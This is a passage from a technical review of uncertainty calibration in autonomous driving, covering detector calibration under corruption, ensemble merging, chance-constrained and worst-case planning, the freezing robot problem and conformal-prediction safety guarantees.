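where s is a fitted number that controls how strongly density matters. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, density can change the temperature by at most 20%. With T = 1.5, a raw confidence of 90% becomes 81% at average density and between 77 and 86% at the extremes. The isotonic version adds up the confidence and the density, each with a fitted weight, and then fits the rising curve to that sum.

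The correction is fitted only on uncorrupted calibration data, so its size is an extrapolation if heavy snow pushes densities far below any in those data. The corrupted test was also not fully independent because, according to the paper's appendix, the 20% limit was chosen partly based on results on corrupted data. The isotonic version has no such limit, so this lack of independence does not affect its figures.

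### Results on ordinary and corrupted data

The researchers trained the detectors on the nuScenes training set and split the validation set in order, with 40% for calibration and 60% for testing. Monte Carlo dropout used six passes, and the deep ensemble used six separately trained detectors. To test the detectors under distribution shift, the researchers used MultiCorrupt, a version of nuScenes with ten types of corruption at three severities. The detailed results cover five types for the camera (snow, fog, motion blur, excess brightness and darkness) and six for lidar (snow, fog, motion blur, missing beams, missing points and misalignment).

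The table gives detection calibration errors in percentage points. The study has no corrupted-data results for dropout or ensembles.

| Method | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.5 | – | 16.5 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 9.1 | – | 16.0 | – |
| Temperature scaling, class-wise | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
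| Isotonic regression, one curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, class-wise | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with density, class-wise | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a separate curve for each class, partly because the measure weights all ten classes equally, while a single curve mostly follows the common ones. Two methods that build calibration into training, Cal-DETR and another also designed for 2D images, gave no clear benefit on either sensor.

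Under corruption, class-wise isotonic regression removed 43% of the camera error and about two thirds of the lidar error, without any information about the weather. Global isotonic regression reduced the camera error only from 13.0 to 12.0 points. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the ordinary calibrators end up close to the uncalibrated detector under corruption, which is a fair description of the global calibrators on camera data but not of the class-wise ones.

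The further gain from density was small and uneven. On camera images, density cut the error in darkness from 8.4 to 6.5 points but raised it from 5.9 to 6.9 in fog and from 6.3 to 6.7 in motion blur. Without the darkness results, plain isotonic regression would have been slightly ahead, at 7.2 against 7.4. On lidar data, density helped with missing beams and misalignment but increased the error in snow (from 7.4 to 9.0) and in fog. The results have no margins of error, so an average difference of 0.2 points means little.

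Density worked better on the location-aware measure. The camera error fell under all five corruptions, from 24.3 to 22.2 points on average, and the lidar error fell from 11.1 to 9.3. Unfamiliar queries may be a better sign that a box is misplaced than that there is no object.

It also did better in a new city. The researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector on the Boston scenes and tested it in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The error was 10.1 points without calibration, 5.1 with class-wise isotonic regression and 3.6 with density added. This test is closer than artificial fog to what a company faces when it expands to another city, but it covers only one pair of cities.

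Kuzucu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2D detection on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from a car's camera. Isotonic regression cut a location-aware error from 20.3 to 9.0 points on ordinary images, from 18.5 to 10.0 in synthetic fog, and from 21.4 to 16.4 under a mixture of corruptions. The mixture also raised the detector's overall error score, which combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes, from 57 to 80 out of 100, and calibration did not reduce it.

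### Why dropout and ensembles did badly

Classifiers are easy to combine because each one scores the same list of classes, but six detectors return six lists of boxes, and software has to work out which boxes belong to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group nearby boxes of the same class, dropped any box not grouped with another, and averaged the boxes in each group.

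nuScenes scenes are crowded, with rows of cones and barriers, and the clustering often merged neighbours. If two cones stand half a metre apart, merging them leaves one box in the gap between them, and one cone vanishes from the output. The camera detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, fell from 38.3 to 36.9 with dropout and to 33.2 with the ensemble. The researchers tried other distance measures and grouping thresholds, and twelve samples instead of six, without success.

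Merging is a weaker explanation for the poor error bars. Mixing boxes from two different objects should make the spread within a group too large, but most of the spreads were too small. For object centres on camera data, the miscalibration area was 28.9% for the ensemble and 35.9% for dropout. A likely cause is that the researchers used only the spread and left out the aleatoric part, which is the variance that each member predicts. They also compared uncalibrated ensembles with calibrated single detectors, even though isotonic regression can correct an ensemble's confidence too.

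Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) studied the merging problem in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, testing combinations of similarity measures and clustering methods on a 2D detector with dropout. They found that a poor combination could badly degrade the detector and make its uncertainty unreliable. Where merging worked, ensembles tended to outperform dropout, as in the experiments described in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020).

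More recent evidence also favours ensembles in 2D. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) tested a related type of detector on Cityscapes. The calibration error was 11.8 points for the plain detector, 10.9 with dropout and 9.8 with an ensemble of five. In synthetic fog, the figures were 17.1, 14.6 and 12.1. Their rule for merging confidences took the highest value in each group and reduced it if some members had missed the object. When they instead averaged the confidences in their own five-part method, as Beemelmanns and colleagues did in theirs, the error rose from 10.4 to 14.1. However, averaging may not have been the main fault in the nuScenes study, because it made Yang and colleagues' detector underconfident, while the nuScenes ensemble was still overconfident.

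Sampling methods have also done worse than alternatives in tasks without crowded boxes. *OCCUQ* (2025), which shares four authors with *Query2Uncertainty*, labelled each small cube of space around the car as empty or occupied, so there were no boxes to merge. Feature density still beat dropout and ensembles at recognising corrupted scenes. In the racing-car study by Manchingal and colleagues, a Bayesian network was the least accurate of three classifiers on the seven track shapes. The nuScenes result is good evidence against simple merging in crowded 3D scenes, but weak evidence against ensembles in general.

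### Computing cost

A variance head needs only a few extra outputs, and a fitted isotonic curve is little more than a lookup table. Density estimation takes more computation. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the normalising flow took 8.99 milliseconds for a batch of 300. At ten frames a second, that would be about 9% of the time available for each frame. A simpler estimator, which describes the training examples as a mixture of bell curves, took 0.58 milliseconds and had a third as many parameters.

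The mixture needs less computation than the flow, but it lost most of the benefit for class confidence. On corrupted camera images, the error was 7.45 points without a density estimate, 7.43 with the mixture and 7.21 with the flow. The mixture kept most of the gain for the position of the box, where the scores were 3.78, 3.61 and 3.55%. An engineer who mainly wants better error bars on position could therefore use the mixture.

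Sampling takes even longer, unless the passes run in parallel. Yang and colleagues timed the decoder, the part of the network that turns image features into boxes. It took 10.7 milliseconds for the plain detector, 53.4 for five ensemble members run one after another, and 18.4 for five dropout passes run together. Their own method, which runs five groups of queries through one decoder, also took 18.4. These figures understate the time a full ensemble like the one in the nuScenes study would take, because the members in Yang's ensemble shared the earlier part of the network.

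### Missed objects and rare errors

The three-bin example contained 143 detections that matched a car. The detector missed 57 cars if the scenes contained 200, and 557 if they contained 700. The calibration error is 5.7 points in both cases, because a missed car has no confidence score and so isn't counted. Scoring the labelled objects instead of the detections would count the misses but leave out false alarms. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) makes this trade-off for a related measure.

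In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) looked for the highest confidence threshold at which a 2D camera detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. They used conformal risk control, which sets a slightly lower limit on the calibration images to account for the sample size. With 100 images, for example, the limit is 19.2%.

A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back to 20% or less, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. For 11 to 18% of objects, there was no matching detection even at a confidence of 0.1%, so correcting the confidence scores cannot recover them. The detector had learned from everyday photographs. One trained for driving would probably miss fewer objects, but its misses would still go unnoticed while the car was driving. Some researchers train a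 second network to flag frames that contain a miss, as in *LFA* (2026). The braking system discussed later uses a monitor for unfamiliar inputs as a safety component.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-examined four public datasets, including Cityscapes but not nuScenes, and found clearly visible objects that the original annotators had missed. When a detector finds one of these objects, the detection counts as a false alarm, which makes the detector look more overconfident than it is.

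An average can also hide a serious error in one class. With ten classes weighted equally, a 10-point rise in the error for pedestrians raises the average by only 1 point. The error varies within a class too. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* found that it grew towards the edges of the image, where a person stepping off the kerb close to the car first appears. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression fit the dataset as a whole and do not guarantee a better confidence for any particular detection, as *Can We Trust You?* (2019) pointed out. Taylor and colleagues' corrected probabilities, for example, were almost perfectly calibrated on a large driving dataset, with an error of 0.11 points, yet in real fog 17% of the boxes given a probability of about 9% were real objects.

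Beemelmanns and colleagues did not connect their detectors to a planner, so they did not test whether better calibration leads to better driving. The benchmark also discards every detection with a confidence below 5%, although some of these could justify braking. With the losses used earlier for the pedestrian at the kerb, a 4% chance that someone is standing in the lane is forty times the probability needed to justify braking.

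## Planning around uncertain predictions in simulated traffic

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested only the detector. Shah and colleagues tested the next two stages, prediction and planning. They connected trajectory predictors to a planner that uses their uncertainty estimates, and ran the planner in a driving simulation.

The same planner was paired with two predictors. Trajectron++ receives the past positions and motion of each road user. HAICU, the predictor from *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, has the same basic design but also receives the detector's class probabilities. If passing uncertainty between modules helps, as McAllister and colleagues argued, the car should drive better with HAICU.

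Both predictors output several possible futures for each nearby vehicle, such as going straight or turning right, and the probability of each future. Within each future, they describe the vehicle's position at each moment by a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how far the error spreads in each direction.

### The chance constraint

A chance constraint keeps the probability of a collision below a set limit. Shah and colleagues build theirs in two steps. They first draw an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with probability p. It consists of all points y for which

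(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ β, where β = −2 ln(1 − p)

For p = 95%, β is 5.99. They then enlarge the ellipse to account for the vehicles' dimensions. Two identical cars facing the same way overlap when their centres are less than a car's length apart lengthwise and less than a car's width apart sideways. Centring a rectangle twice as long and twice as wide as a car on every point of the ellipse therefore gives the region that the driverless car's centre must avoid. If it stays outside that region, the cars cannot collide while the other car's centre is within the ellipse, so the probability of a collision is at most 1 − p.

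If the error has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the ellipse is a circle with radius σ√β. A standard deviation of 0.5 metres adds a margin of 1.22 metres at p = 95%, and 2.63 metres at p = 99.9999%. Two cars driving in the middle of neighbouring lanes 3.5 metres wide have their centres 3.5 metres apart. If each car is 1.9 metres wide, the 95% margin requires 3.12 metres between centres, so one can pass the other, but the 99.9999% margin requires 4.53 metres, which rules out passing.

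The extra 1.4 metres makes a miss 50,000 times rarer only if the error is still Gaussian that far from the predicted position. If the predictor fails to foresee a lane change in one case out of 1,000, the other car will leave the larger circle in about one case out of 1,000, rather than the one in a million that a Gaussian implies.

Shah and colleagues call their region the smallest that achieves the guarantee, but it is stricter than the guarantee requires. Another vehicle can hit a car just outside the 95% region only if its predicted position is off by more than 1.22 metres in that car's direction. Under the Gaussian, the chance of this is at most 0.7%, well below the 5% that the guarantee allows. But the limit applies separately to each vehicle and each moment. With five vehicles and ten planned moments, fifty chances of 0.7% could add up to as much as 36%, although errors at successive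 moments largely coincide. The planner's setting p is therefore not the probability of a safe drive.

The planner treats these regions as constraints and looks for a smooth path close to its route over the next ten time steps. It makes a separate plan for each possible future, but all the plans must share a first action. The car can therefore wait to see whether another car turns before it commits to braking or driving on. It carries out the first action and then plans again.

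### Driving scores on nuPlan

The tests used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes how it scores a planner. The score for each 15-second scenario is a weighted average of marks for progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if everything kept its current speed. Causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces the scenario's score to zero.

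These tests were closed-loop, meaning the car's decisions affected the situations it faced next. The other vehicles reacted to it according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Shah and colleagues added a baseline predictor that assumes every vehicle will keep its current velocity. The table gives averages with standard errors for planning 3 and 8 seconds ahead.

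| Predictor | Score, 3 s | Score, 8 s | Progress, 8 s | Time to collision, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 2.5 ± 0.7 s |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 1.2 ± 0.4 s |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 1.7 ± 0.8 s |

At 8 seconds, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is more than three times its standard error, assuming the results are independent. Its lead over constant velocity is only 1.2 times the standard error, and at 3 seconds the two are nearly equal. The study is good evidence that this planner drives better with HAICU than with Trajectron++ when it looks far ahead, but weak evidence that the planner needs a learned predictor.

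### What explains the difference

Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's success to passing on class uncertainty and to better calibration. The first explanation cannot apply directly to the driving tests, because nuPlan supplies no class probabilities for HAICU to pass on. The researchers trained both predictors on another dataset that does include them, so HAICU may have learned something useful there. The difference between the predictors could also come from chance variation between their training runs.

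The evidence on calibration is mixed. On nuPlan at 8 seconds, the expected calibration error, adapted to positions, was 0.13 for both learned predictors, HAICU and Trajectron++, and 0.14 for constant velocity. At 3 seconds, HAICU, the predictor with the best driving score, had the highest error at 0.19, compared with 0.17 for Trajectron++ and 0.08 for constant velocity.

HAICU did better than Trajectron++ on negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, scoring 1.95 against 3.29 at 8 seconds. From this, Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the whole distribution predicts driving performance better than the accuracy of the predicted positions. However, the planner drove much better with constant-velocity predictions than with Trajectron++, even though constant velocity scored 1,720. That score was so high because its standard deviation is always 14 centimetres, while its average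 error was 3.9 metres.

Another possible explanation is the size of the keep-out regions. The average entropy of the predictions at 8 seconds implies a typical standard deviation of about 2.4 metres for Trajectron++ and 1 metre for HAICU. At p = 95%, the margins would be 5.9 and 2.3 metres. A planner that must stay 5.9 metres clear of everything, in addition to allowing for the vehicles' own dimensions, has little room to drive.

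In one test, the researchers multiplied the predicted covariances by factors from a quarter to five before passing them to the planner. HAICU scored 0.73 with unscaled covariances, 0.64 at five times the covariance, and a best of 0.77 at one third. Reducing the covariances to a third made the car less cautious, so it drove closer to other vehicles. Its average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds, while progress rose from 0.60 to 0.68.

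These differences are small compared with the noise. The unscaled version of HAICU had scored 0.79 in the main comparison, higher than the best rescaled version, and Shah and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also report that Trajectron++ responded erratically to rescaling, which they attribute to its poor calibration. But its overall score fell fairly steadily, from 0.58 when the covariance was multiplied by 0.25 to 0.47 when it was multiplied by 5.

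The size of the predicted regions does not fully explain the difference in scores. Trajectron++ with a quarter of its covariance and HAICU with double its covariance had similar typical standard deviations, about 1.2 and 1.3 metres, but scored 0.58 and 0.71 respectively. HAICU's regions must therefore also have been better placed. In one example, a car behind was about to turn right. HAICU gave the turn a rising probability as the car approached the junction, but Trajectron++ did not predict the turn, so the planner using its predictions avoided the wrong places.

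### How far nuPlan scores can be trusted

In nuPlan, the planner receives the true positions and speeds of other road users, with no detection or localisation errors. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* criticises prediction benchmarks in general for assuming such idealised inputs. nuPlan therefore tests how a planner handles uncertainty about what other road users will do, but not about where they are.

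Even for the first purpose, simple methods are hard to beat. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues built a planner that uses constant-velocity forecasts with no error estimates. It simulates 15 candidate paths, scores them by rules resembling the benchmark's own, and brakes hard if the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds. It scored 92 out of 100 in reactive traffic. The plain Intelligent Driver Model scored 77, close to HAICU's 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1, though the comparison with HAICU is rough because the scenario sets may differ. The constant-velocity planner was still slightly ahead of the new learned planner presented in *MDG* in late 2025.

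One reason is that planners can correct their plans along the way. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each planned path, so a forecast that is badly wrong at eight seconds often does no harm. Many scenarios are also easy, so *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) selected 50 in which the car had to interact with others, and replayed the other vehicles' recorded movements. It compared a planner that considers only the most likely future with one that prepares for several.

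A simple motion formula scored 0.70 with the single-future planner, as high as the best learned predictor. With the planner that prepares for several futures, the formula scored 0.75 and the learned predictors scored 0.79 to 0.85. Every predictor scored higher with the second planner, which is clearer evidence for planning with several futures than the comparison by Shah and colleagues. However, with 50 scenarios, a single collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points.

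Bouzidi and colleagues also found that more accurate predictors did not always lead to better driving. Some predictors changed their forecasts abruptly, which made the single-future planner drive jerkily. A version of one model with 86% fewer parameters was slightly less accurate on its test data, but it matched the full model with the single-future planner and scored 0.85 to the full model's 0.82 with the other planner. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning (2025)* reports that better predictions did go with better driving across a series of larger and smaller models. The difference in methods may partly explain the disagreement, because that study turned the prediction models themselves into driving policies, while Bouzidi and colleagues passed the forecasts to a separate planner.

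Planners' scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. Vehicles in the standard traffic follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they react only to what is directly ahead in their lane and will not shift sideways or give way at a junction as a human driver might. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced these vehicles with ones that had learned from recorded traffic. On a set of hard scenarios, the constant-velocity planner's score fell from 75 to 67, while most learned planners' scores rose, one of them from 60 to 73. Replaying the human driver's recorded driving scored 69 in the standard traffic and 86 in the learned traffic, which suggests that the standard benchmark partly measures how well a planner copes with unnatural traffic. Shah and colleagues used the standard traffic, so their ranking might change in the more realistic version.

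### Over-caution and the freezing robot

Uncertainty about a car's future position grows quickly. If its speed is uncertain by 0.5 metres per second, its position is uncertain by 1.5 metres after three seconds and by 4 metres after eight. Between those times, the 95% margin grows from 3.7 to 9.8 metres, which is wider than two lanes. With a few such cars nearby, the keep-out regions may cover every path, and a planner that stays out of them has to stop.

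In the freezing robot problem, described in Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), a robot stops or makes needless detours because its planner rates every path as unsafe. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the term to milder cases, such as a driverless car creeping across an intersection. Too much caution is itself unsafe if the machine stops where others do not expect it to. Trautman also describes a robot that hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

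The obvious remedy is to reduce the stated uncertainty. Some earlier planners held it constant throughout the forecast because the robot would soon take new measurements and replan. The constant-velocity baseline in the nuPlan study also holds it constant, which helps explain why it drove well despite its unrealistic error estimates.

Trautman argued that better forecasts of individuals cannot solve the problem. Even if a robot knew exactly where each person would walk, it would find no gap in a group approaching shoulder to shoulder, because the forecast assumes that nobody will react to the robot. But people make room for one another, so his planner predicted the robot's and the people's movements jointly, with a term that assigns low probability to near-collisions. He tested it against other planners in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. At densities approaching one person per square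 metre, it performed about as well as a remote human operator, while a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his.

Overstating uncertainty can also make a robot reckless instead of cautious. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, simulated a small robot among pedestrians in a corridor. They made it overconfident or underconfident about its own position and the pedestrians' movements. The table shows the results in the densest crowd.

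| Pedestrian forecasts | Robot's own position | Reached the goal | Average speed | Predicted risk per step | Steps too close to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overconfident | overconfident | 88% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| overconfident | underconfident | 47% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| underconfident | overconfident | 95% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| underconfident | underconfident | 67% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

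The robot moved more slowly but reached its goal most often when only the pedestrian forecasts were underconfident. When the estimate of its own position was also underconfident, the robot sped up and failed in a third of the runs. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. Their planner adds up the probability that a person will be where the robot is going, and underconfidence spreads that probability over a larger area, leaving less of it in any one place.

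Suppose a pedestrian's predicted position is 1.5 metres to one side of the robot, and they collide if they come within 0.8 metres of each other in both directions. The collision probability is about 1% if the prediction's standard deviation is 0.3 metres, 13% if it is 1 metre, and 4% if it is 3 metres. A planner with a 5% limit would reject the path when the standard deviation is 1 metre but accept it at 3 metres, where the prediction is least certain. The ellipse that Shah and colleagues use avoids this flaw because it always grows with the stated uncertainty. But with a standard deviation of 3 metres, its 95% margin would be 7.3 metres, and the robot would probably freeze.

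In all four settings, the robot was too close to a person far more often than it predicted. Even in the most cautious setting, it predicted a risk of 1.6% per step, but the true figure was 4.1%. The limit in the chance constraint is therefore a poor guide to the real collision rate unless someone checks the predicted risks against outcomes. Serfling and colleagues note that researchers rarely do this for planners.

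### Worst-case rules

Another approach assumes limits on what other road users will do, rather than assigning probabilities to their behaviour, and keeps the car safe against everything within those limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

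For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B, while the rear car accelerates at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder.

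Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. Once the gap falls below that distance, the rear car must brake after its response time until the gap is safe again. If the assumptions hold, it cannot hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* confirmed this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems.

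The rule has advantages over a chance constraint. It requires no estimate of how likely the front car is to brake, so it does not depend on that probability being well calibrated or on the tail of a normal distribution being accurate. The car can also treat each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, so the proof still holds in heavy traffic. The assumptions are a few physical numbers that a regulator can set and a court can examine after a crash.

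Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that testing alone cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough. Confirming their target of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They argue that a simulator does not solve this, because it may reproduce one planner's accident rate but miss how another planner's odd behaviour confuses human drivers. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including untested ones.

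RSS guarantees that the car will never cause an accident, provided others behave within reasonable limits. The car can still be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it. Assuming these limits also keeps the car from freezing. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would rise from 29 to 54 metres, and normal traffic would be impossible. Choosing B, much like choosing p, therefore involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness. With a low B, the proof fails whenever a driver brakes harder than assumed.

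Other worst-case planners calculate reachable sets, the areas that another road user could reach within assumed limits. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s², it could be up to 2 metres ahead of or behind its constant-speed position after one second, 8 metres after two and 32 metres after four. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic (2018)* describes a version by Althoff and colleagues that leaves out behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame. Like RSS, such methods can guarantee that the car will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. Over longer periods, the sets grow so large that they make the planner as over-cautious as a wide ellipse does.

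### Perception errors in a worst-case rule

The formula treats the gap and the speeds as known, but a real car's perception system has to estimate them. If it measures the front vehicle's speed as 20 metres per second when the true speed is 18, the formula gives a safe distance of about 29 metres instead of 34, and the car follows almost 5 metres too close. If perception misses the vehicle altogether, the formula can't be applied. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and its prediction of her path, so a braking-distance rule would have helped only if it had applied to an unclassified object moving towards the lane.

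Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, and they treat sensing errors with probabilities. They propose that at least two independent subsystems detect every object. If each fails dangerously in one hour out of 32,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each subsystem separately with recorded data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough.

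Meeting the target then depends on the subsystems failing independently. Suppose that all failures occur in the 1% of hours with heavy rain, and are independent within those hours. Each subsystem then fails in one rainy hour out of 320, and both fail together about once in ten million hours overall, a hundred times as often as the target allows. To rule this out, engineers would need to measure joint failures in bad conditions, where data are rare and hard to collect.

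A planner can also enlarge each obstacle to allow for errors in perception. Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, trained a network to cover obstacles with several 95% ellipses instead of a single large one, which leaves the robot more free space. The planner then avoids the ellipses as if they were solid objects, but this protects the robot only as often as the ellipses contain the real obstacles.

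## A planner with statistical guarantees among pedestrians

The planners so far base their safety margins on an assumed error distribution or an assumed limit on behaviour. Conformal prediction bases the margin on errors the predictor has actually made, so the margin covers new errors with the chosen probability, whatever their distribution. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) built such a planner for robots and cars among pedestrians and proved an upper limit on the probability that the machine comes too close to anyone during a run.

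### From past errors to a radius

Suppose a predictor forecasts a pedestrian's position one second ahead on 20 occasions that were not used in its training, and an engineer has measured the first 19 errors. If all 20 occasions come from the same conditions and their order carries no information (a property called exchangeability), the twentieth error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. A circle around the twentieth forecast with a radius equal to the largest of the first 19 errors therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing the pedestrian.

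For n past errors and a permitted failure probability d, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one with rank

p = (n + 1)(1 − d), rounded up

as the radius. The argument depends only on ranks, so it works for any predictor. A poor predictor simply gets large circles. If p is greater than n, no past error is large enough and the radius is infinite. The same argument works for sets of answers, such as the possible meanings of an instruction to a robot.

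A planner needs circles for several pedestrians at several future times. For each recorded scene, Lindemann and colleagues take the largest error among all the pedestrians, so that one radius covers everyone. They compute a separate radius for each combination of when a forecast is made and the time it is for. To cover a whole run, they divide the allowed failure probability, d, by the number of time steps. With 20 steps, the circle for each step fails with a probability of at most d/20, so the probability that any of them fails is at most d, however the failures are related.

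The first test had 20 steps and a budget of 5%, or 0.25% per step. With 2,000 calibration scenes, the rank is 2,001 × 0.9975, which rounds up to 1,996. The radius is therefore the 1,996th smallest error, or the fifth largest.

At each step, the planner looks for the sequence of controls that minimizes its objective function while keeping the robot outside every circle by a fixed safety distance. If a pedestrian is inside her circle, the robot is at least that distance away from her. The robot carries out only the first control before planning again, as with Shah and colleagues' planner. This is known as model predictive control. Because the robot replans at every step, the proof uses only the circles for one step ahead. The circles for later steps make the robot less likely to move somewhere with no safe way out.

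### Two tests in simulation

The first test used ORCA, a program that simulates people avoiding one another. Lindemann and colleagues generated 4,500 scenes with three pedestrians each, and used 2,000 for training a neural network predictor, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. Each run lasted 2.5 seconds, divided into steps of an eighth of a second.

In 498 of the 500 test scenes (99.6%, well above the required 95%), all the pedestrians stayed inside the circles computed at the start of the run. A likely reason is that splitting the budget counts failures at different steps as if they never coincided, whereas a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly will often leave several circles in a row. This result describes the forecasts, not the robot's driving. To assess the driving, the researchers compared a robot that planned once with one that replanned at every step. Replanning reduced the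 average penalty, which rises with speed and so also with route length, from 414 to 367, because newer forecasts have smaller circles.

The second test put a car at an intersection in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four pedestrians who walked to random goals at random speeds. The researchers used 1,000 scenes for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds and the car replanned twice a second, for a total of 60 steps. The car broke the safety constraint in 1 of the 100 runs. The circles for one step ahead contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

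Lindemann and colleagues write that this result confirms their theorem, which allows up to 5% of runs to fail. However, the test departed from the theorem in three ways:

- The optimiser could choose plans that entered the circles. The planner's formula for the car's motion did not match the simulated car, so the researchers added slack variables, which let a plan violate a constraint by some amount instead of leaving the planner with no solution.
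- The radii for a given number of steps ahead were similar throughout the run, so the researchers used the smallest of them at all times. That radius is too small for any time at which calibration gave a larger one.
- They divided the 5% budget by 30 although the run had 60 steps. Over 60 steps, the permitted failures add up to 10%.

The researchers say they made the last choice because they had too little calibration data, but 1,500 scenes were enough to divide the budget by 60. Dividing by 60 would have made the radius the largest of the 1,500 errors instead of the second largest.

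The CARLA result is therefore evidence that the planner worked well at one intersection, but the theorem does not cover the version the researchers tested. One failure in 100 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

The 95% is an average over all scenes like those in the calibration data. If 4% of the scenes at a crossing include a child who runs into the road, the circles could fail to contain the child in every one of those scenes and still meet the target.

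The theorem also assumes that the robot's movements do not change how the pedestrians move. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true of a car that drives cautiously. They could not test this assumption because they ran the planner against pedestrian trajectories collected in advance. A real pedestrian may stop when a car approaches, or hurry to cross in front of it. Trautman argued that ignoring such reactions can also make a robot freeze.

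The calibration scenes must also come from the same conditions as the scenes the robot meets in use. A predictor calibrated on commuters may produce circles that are too small for a crowd leaving a football match. The theorem also assumes that the pedestrians' present positions are known, so a pedestrian the detector misses has no circle.

Finally, the theorem applies only if the optimiser finds a solution at every step. If the circles block every path, the robot needs some other rule, such as braking, which may well be safe but is not covered by the proof.

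### Calibration data for strict safety limits

The radius is finite only if the rank p is no greater than n. This requires (n + 1)d to be at least 1, so the smallest possible number of calibration samples is

n = (1 − d) / d

The table shows this for several failure probabilities. Splitting the budget over 20 steps makes d 20 times smaller, which requires about 20 times as many samples.

| Failure probability | Minimum samples | Minimum if split over 20 steps | Samples for 95% certainty, without splitting |
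|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 399 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,999 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 19,999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 10 million | about 200 million | about 30 million |

The basic guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, which is the reason for the last column. With the minimum of 10 million samples, the radius is the largest error in the set, and in about 37% of such sets it is too small to achieve the target. The engineers need about 30 million samples to be 95% sure that their own set gives a large enough radius.

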